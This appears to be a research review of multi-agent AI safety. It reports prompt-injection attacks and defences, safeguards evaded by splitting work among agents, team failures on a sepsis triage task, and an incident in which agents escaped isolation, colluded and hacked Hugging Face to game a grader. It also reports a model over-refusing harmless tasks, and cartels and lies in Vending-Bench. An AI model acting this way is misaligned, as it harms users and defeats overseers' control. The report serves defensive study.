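Naik and colleagues tested a company database with access control. The database agent could open a private table only when a user with the right privileges was asking. The attacker, who lacked those privileges, planted text in a public field. When a privileged user later asked something harmless, the text hijacked the database agent, which fetched social security numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed out. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organized, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 7 to 9 questions and GPT-4.1 about once in every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini never leaked them. Even a rate of 1 in 500 would be dangerous. If 100 employees each asked one question a day, the chance of a leak within five days would be about 63%.

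Released products have been vulnerable too. Naik and colleagues recount that in 2024, within days of Anthropic launching an agent that operates a computer, a security researcher demonstrated an attack in which planted instructions made it run harmful system commands and download a Trojan. The demonstration involved a single agent.

Newer models resist hidden instructions better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, but had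 only one turn to succeed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organizers repeated the competition several times up to August 2026.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports July results for newer models from a test it commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with Claude Code's automatic checks on, and 0.09% succeeded with them off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since updated its review. Because the test had only 72 scenarios, a model with no successful attacks could still be vulnerable in up to about 4% of such situations.

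Both of those tests attacked single agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by adapting AgentDojo, an established injection benchmark, so that an orchestrator had to work through two to four subagents. Without special protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only mean the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

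### Limiting what each agent can do

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared several defences in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. The figures show the highest percentage of attacks that succeeded among three older models, including GPT-4o.

| Where the attack enters | Warnings in prompts only | Tools limited by role | Checks on text between agents | Signed messages | All defences |
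|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19 | 19 | 8.4 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Tool results | 43 | 34 | 9.5 | 43 | 4.6 |
| Messages between agents | 31 | 31 | 31 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28 | 16 | 22 | 18 | 3.4 |

The last column also includes a monitor for unusual communication patterns. The attack texts were finalised before the defences were added, so an attacker who adapts to the defences would probably succeed more often.

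Limiting tools is the most dependable of these measures, because the software that runs the tools enforces the limit regardless of what a prompt contains. In this test, no agent could use a tool outside its role, but the attack success rate for tool results fell only from 43% to 34%, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have. In one of the competition's scenarios, an agent sorting email marked a message about a contract deadline as read, which any sensible permission system would have allowed.

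Permissions can also be harmful only in combination, as happened in Naik and colleagues' system, where the database agent was allowed to read the private table for that user and the mail agent was allowed to send mail. A tighter design would grant access based on the task instead of the person, since a question about someone's department doesn't require social security numbers. It would also let the mail agent write only to approved addresses.

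People tend to loosen rules as they get tired of approving things. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole language such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can. Claude Code now suspends such broad rules while its automatic checks are on.

### Keeping readers away from powerful actions

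For work such as sorting support requests, Anthropic recommends a "quarantine" in which agents that read untrusted public content cannot take high-privilege actions, and other agents act on what they report. If hidden instructions hijack an agent that reads this content, it can't delete files or send money itself.

It can still write a report. The web reader in the example had no mail tool, so it was already in quarantine, but the contract went out anyway. Separation stops an attack only if something also limits what the reader can pass to the agent that acts.

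### Passing only structured fields

One defense is to restrict the reader to values from a fixed list. The `status` field in the contract audit has only three permitted values, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. The `quote` and `note` fields accept any text, so they can contain instructions even when the output matches the schema. The audit's program can search for the quote in the contract without showing it to another model, and it can send the notes to a person.

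A supplier could still cause a false answer by hiding a sentence in its contract that makes the reader return "present", and the audit would then skip the contract. Many jobs also can't be reduced to a few fixed values. Priya, for example, needs a summary in prose.

Paul and Nandy apply a looser version of the same idea to text passed between agents. Their checks combine a schema, a length limit, and a small model that looks for instructions among the data. The checks cut the success rate of attacks through tool results to 9.5%, but wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. They had no effect on attacks through messages between agents, even though they inspected those messages.

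### Tracking where text came from

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues from 2025, turns this into running software by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program before anything opens the page:

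```
page = read_page(supplier_site)
summary = quarantined_model("List the certificates", page)
send_email(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

The planted sentence can affect the summary, but it can't add a second email because the program has no line for one.

Splitting the models doesn't protect the values that fill in the plan. If the program had to take Priya's address from the page, the attacker could replace it with another. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call. A policy could stop the contract from going to anyone outside the company, however plausible the request. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original, single-agent AgentDojo.

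Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can disappear between agents, a failure they call "boundary laundering". They built a system of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database did not change the orchestrator's or database agent's program. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which carried the instruction, into its brief for the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole brief as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the attacker.

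Whenever an agent can read untrusted data and include it in another agent's brief, some request will make the second agent's plan depend on that data. This is true even with a single subagent, if it reports to its parent and the parent then calls it again. Protecting each agent separately therefore can't guarantee that the whole system follows a plan based only on trusted text.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each brief into a `message` and `variables`. The `message` contains instructions, which the next agent's privileged model reads. The `variables` contain data, which only that agent's program and quarantined model can open. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the mail agent would receive the message "send this summary to Priya" and the summary as a variable. The labels stay attached to the data, so a policy can apply across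 the whole system.

Across five models, multi-CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to zero. Running CaMeL separately in each agent had already reduced it to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another. The drawback appeared in ordinary use, tested on 97 tasks with no attack present.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without protection | Tasks completed without protection | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
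|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

GPT-4.1 was highly vulnerable to the attacks, but the protection reduced the number of tasks it completed by more than two thirds. GPT-5.5 completed about 20 fewer tasks with the protection, even though the attacks never worked on it in this test. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, the protection lowered its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

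On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5%, and Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest for the strongest models, which is only partly right given Fable 5's result.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned a result. CaMeL couldn't add the step, as an ordinary agent would, because its program was already fixed. In other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

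Multi-CaMeL also doesn't stop hostile text from making a summary false or steering the program into one of its existing branches. The software that tracks labels misses some indirect influences, such as when a value depends on which branch ran. The guarantee covers only systems in which each subagent has one parent, so it excludes groups of agents that message each other freely or share a memory.

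Signing messages is the most effective of Paul and Nandy's defences between agents, but a signature proves only which agent sent a report. A hijacked reader agent would sign its report as usual, so the record of earlier contributors that accompanies each signature matters more than the signature.

### How Claude Code treats prompts that no person typed

Claude Code tracks the origin of prompts, but not of every value. In its auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews most risky actions before they run. A user can lift some of its blocks by approving a specific action in the conversation, so an attacker would benefit from text that merely looked like the user's approval.

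Workflow scripts can pass along hidden instructions because they can build a subagent's prompt from earlier outputs. Suppose one subagent reads a public bug report and the script pastes its answer into the next subagent's prompt. If the report contained a fake approval for deleting a database, that approval would be part of what looks like an ordinary request. To prevent this, Anthropic has Claude Code mark the prompt as text that the script computed, so the classifier that reviews the subagent's actions does not treat it as a request from the user.

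Similarly, the keyword `ultracode` in a prompt makes Claude write a workflow only if a person types it. The keyword has no effect in a scheduled task or in a comment on a code change that software relays into the conversation. Otherwise, a stranger could start an expensive run by leaving a comment. An application built on Claude Code can label keyboard input as human, so the rule depends on that application labeling input correctly.

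Anthropic says the classifier also never receives what tools return, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. It reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts, its actions during the run, and its work and report at the end. If the classifier finds something suspicious in the report, the parent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

Even with these protections, a subagent can read hostile text and act on it. The markings only keep that text from carrying the user's authority, and the classifier still has to recognize the harmful action. In tests, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic recommends blocking anything that must never happen with a fixed rule that no conversation can override.

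Few systems seem this systematic. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found in May 2026 that most deployed defences against injections passing between agents were improvised.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the traditional last defence, but the evidence that it works is poor. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 hired testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

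The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. Still, the gap is too large for either reason to explain all of it.

People pay more attention to bigger and rarer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though no doubt often for reasons other than safety. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for a few serious actions. Users can write "ask" rules that, for example, require a person's consent before Claude uploads code. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier.

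A careful user also needs to know where a request came from. A prompt asking to send the contract to the supplier's records address looks routine, and the user could spot the problem only if the prompt also showed that the address came from a web page.

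## Judging the risks of the whole system

In the supplier example, someone who tested the web reader or the mail agent alone would probably have passed it, yet together they sent a contract to a stranger. The same problem arises with harms much worse than a leaked contract, and the general argument goes like this:

1. Safety tests mostly examine one model at a time.
2. A composed system can do things that no test of its parts looked for.
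3. Good test results for every part therefore do not show that the whole is safe.

The conclusion is about evidence. A composed system may be perfectly safe, but someone has to test it as a system to find out.

### How well the argument holds up

Safety tests mostly examine one model at a time. In August 2026, Anderson reviewed system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, for *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. In that test, Claude lied to rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

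Evaluators such as METR run models in scaffolds with tools, but they rarely test groups of agents or the products customers build.

A composed system can do things its parts were not tested for. In one sense this is trivial, because a model without tools cannot delete a file. It matters more if people relied on tests of the separate parts to rule out a harm that the whole system can still cause.

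One reply is that most harmful actions, such as moving money or deleting a file, still pass through a single call, where the model can decline or a fixed rule can block the request. This is a good reason to put the strictest checks on the calls that carry out actions. But the model making the call may not have enough information to object, as with the mail agent and the contract. Some harms also involve no harmful call at all, such as when a hospital's software misses sick patients because nobody tested it properly.

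When one agent refuses a task, another may also end up doing it. In one case, a coding agent declined to write a harmful program, and a file-reading agent wrote it instead. Suppose 700 copies of an agent each refuse a request 99% of the time, independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in 1,000. So a refusal rate that looks excellent in a test of one agent gives almost no protection if one willing copy is enough to carry out the request.

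### Misuse of combined models

A model can pass a misuse test because it refuses to help or because it isn't capable enough to help. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired models of these two kinds. Versions of Claude 3 were capable but nearly always refused the harmful requests, while weaker open models usually complied but often did the work badly.

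One task, with 300 test cases, was to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Splitting the task into the same steps but giving them all to one model helped little or not at all, so the gain came from combining the models. Claude never had to produce anything harmful, so training it to refuse more reliably would not have prevented this.

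The 43% comes from the pairing with the largest gain. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25% to 31%. Another model, GPT-4, judged the programs, and all of these models are now old. The result still supports the argument well, because the argument requires only a capable model that refuses and a weaker one that complies. People can also remove much of an open model's tendency to refuse by retraining it.

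### The 2025 espionage campaign

An attacker can also divide a harmful job among copies of one model, so that no copy sees what the job is for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Claude agents this way. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

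The operators told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and had it divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to subagents. Anderson regards this as a clear case of safety measures that work on single agents but fail on a group, since neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the separate tasks.

Anthropic reports that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

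Some security researchers doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others check the story and look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work Claude did. It does not measure how much easier Claude made the attack, and people still made the main decisions.

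The case is therefore good evidence that dividing a job can get it past a model's refusals, but weak evidence about how much additional damage such agents cause. Anthropic was eventually able to detect the campaign because it received all the calls. If an attacker spread the work over several companies' models, no single company would see all of it.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

A group can also do harm when no one involved is malicious. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. The study used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement.

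In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

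(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

so the budget allows treatment for only 14. A program that stays within it misses at least half the cases, while one that catches 27 of the 28 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

The team had a manager, which could read the files but not edit them, and eight coders, each assigned one part of the program. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower with the team than with a single agent, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, it was only 1 and 5 points lower, respectively.

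That pattern did not hold in another task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another, even with the same model.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read every run and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. The researchers then estimated how much each change to the ordinary team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of that increase remained after accounting for the three behaviours.

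| Change to the ordinary team | Improvement, in points | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and can change any file. Appointing one seems to work by ensuring that somebody tests and fixes the program. The safety document, which the manager writes before dividing the work, hardly affected testing or fixing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 the news recommender still scored 8 points below the single agent's.

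Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either. Group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but its average effect could be due to chance.

The explanation is less certain than the gap. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Unlike many real teams of agents, the ordinary team also had no way to exchange messages, so a coder that found a problem elsewhere couldn't simply report it.

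The researchers also tested ten consulting jobs, some harmless and others ethically dubious, such as helping a client evade sanctions. With Opus 4.1, a team's proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps.

### Agents that work for different people

A safety lead is possible when one developer controls the whole team, but agents increasingly interact with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such interactions with up to five models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted something from the same limited resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other.

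The table gives results for the two Claude models. The computing and code figures are percentages of the best possible outcome. The clinic figures are percentages of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing one altogether.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for overnight computing jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
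| Time to merge code before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did.

The failures had different causes. In the computing scenarios, a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. In the group bookings, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order (94% to 99% of the time), but that agent received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. In the clinic, the silent teams shared the patients' notes but could not send private messages. With Opus 5, they did better than teams whose agents could message each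 other, 81.0% to 69.5%.

The remedies differed too. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget at every team size, but letting only a lead place group orders worked no better than running the same task again. A rule in the ordering software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better, fixing 73% of the failed runs with Opus 5, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator, although the coordinator did not get those instructions.

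A group of agents can score well while treating individuals badly. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. Opus 5 agents never did this. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

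Many users also can't have this ideal coordinator, because rival companies will not give all their plans to one agent. Without a coordinator, agents may fight over what they share. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents had to convert the same code into different programming languages. Anderson reports that the agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

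Agents can do badly together even without a conflict. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which 129 of 240 people averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The paper attributes this to similar models responding in the same way to the same warning. Each agent's choice was plausible, so a test of one agent would not have revealed the problem.

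### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case of agents going wrong together happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages in a software store that all the agents used. It asked for help on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to some of its servers, login details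 and private data.

The agents had already worked out the hidden codes. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed a grader would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave this as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the codes alone.

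#### What numbers and communication added

The message board made one agent's discovery available to all the agents. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and a way into its servers the next day. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack. The agent that had started the board also passed its notes to a new agent with a much larger budget, and that agent then directed work by hundreds of others.

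The agents did some things that a single agent could not have done. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader handles that answer. Agents on the board arranged for this information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, after others argued that the results would help hundreds of agents.

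The board probably affected the agents' willingness as well. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and decided to stay away, and another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. Individual refusals made little difference to the group.

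#### What had other causes

Many tasks had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that agents had probably learned to seek each other out from collaborative training.

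OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to its technical report, the models ran without the system prompts, automatic reviews and protections against hacking that its products have. METR thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The isolation failed because all the agents had access to the same software store.

People also missed early signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not realize the agents' messages to each other were important.

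#### How to weigh the two

It is hard to tell how much the board changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. METR read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that had not. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model.

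In an experiment by Anthropic, coordinated agents found about as many security flaws as separate agents that used the same number of tokens. The number of tokens may matter more than coordination, as with Anthropic's research system. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, which require attackers to connect several weaknesses before defenders respond.

Most likely, the agents were already willing to cheat, and communication turned widespread cheating into one sustained attack. Testing one agent on an impossible task, with safeguards off, could have revealed that willingness, but not that hundreds of agents would pool their discoveries and work for each other. The incident is therefore less direct evidence than the sepsis experiment that safe parts can form an unsafe system, because these agents were unsafe individually.

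### Who answers for a composed system

OpenAI built the models, ran the scaffold and chose the tests, so its responsibility was fairly clear. In most products, different organizations do these things. Suppose a hospital buys the sepsis program from a software company, which built it with a team of agents that all run on another company's model. The program fails to detect sepsis in a patient. The model had passed its developer's safety tests, each part of the program worked as intended, and the hospital followed the instructions, so it is hard to say who is responsible.

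The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the parts needed to use it, such as an interface. The model's developer must document it and give companies that build on it the information they need. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

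The software company is the system's provider because it sells the product under its own name. If the intended use is high-risk, as patient triage generally is, the provider must manage the risks and test the system for that use. As the deployer, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that added its own agents to the product might become responsible for testing the result.

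These duties do not settle who compensates the patient's family. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and it can make the producer of a faulty component liable along with the producer of the whole product. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can then dispute their shares among themselves.

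In this example, the software company is the most responsible. It chose to use a team, and only it could easily have compared the team's program with one written by a single agent. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the harm arose between agents that belong to different organisations, as in the scenarios Paliskara and colleagues tested, because nobody designed that group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, provides a framework for this kind of deployment.

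The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, narrows the gap between testing models and testing systems. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, it asks developers to run evaluations with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use, and to get results from the model as skillfully as likely attackers would. It also lists collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies for developers to consider. But developers can only reproduce the systems they know about, which leaves much of the testing to whoever builds the product.

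Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone has done that testing. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper et al., 2025) covered 67 deployed agent systems and found that about 19% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% disclosed an external safety evaluation. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al.), covered 30 prominent agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some companies may run tests without publishing the results, but a customer who wants to build on such an agent can't count on that.

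### A checklist before deployment

1. List every model, tool, permission and data source, with the organisation responsible for each. Name a person who can stop the whole system.
2. Write down the harms that the parts could cause together, even if none could cause them alone. Test for these in the complete system, with its real permissions but fake accounts and data.
3. Give a single agent the same tasks, including some where safety conflicts with cost or speed. Compare how safe the results are as well as how often each version succeeds.
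4. Run as many agents at once as the product will use, along with agents that serve other people. Record the results for each user as well as the average.
5. Include some impossible tasks, and check that agents can report failure without penalty and do so.
6. Make one agent responsible for the final result and let it change any part. Put irreversible actions behind a rule in ordinary software.
7. Look for any storage or service through which supposedly separate agents could exchange messages. Monitor activity across all the agents, preferably with a different model.
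8. Decide in advance which warning signs will stop the system, and make sure that the people who receive alerts know this.
9. Repeat the tests after any change to a model, a tool, a permission or the number of agents.
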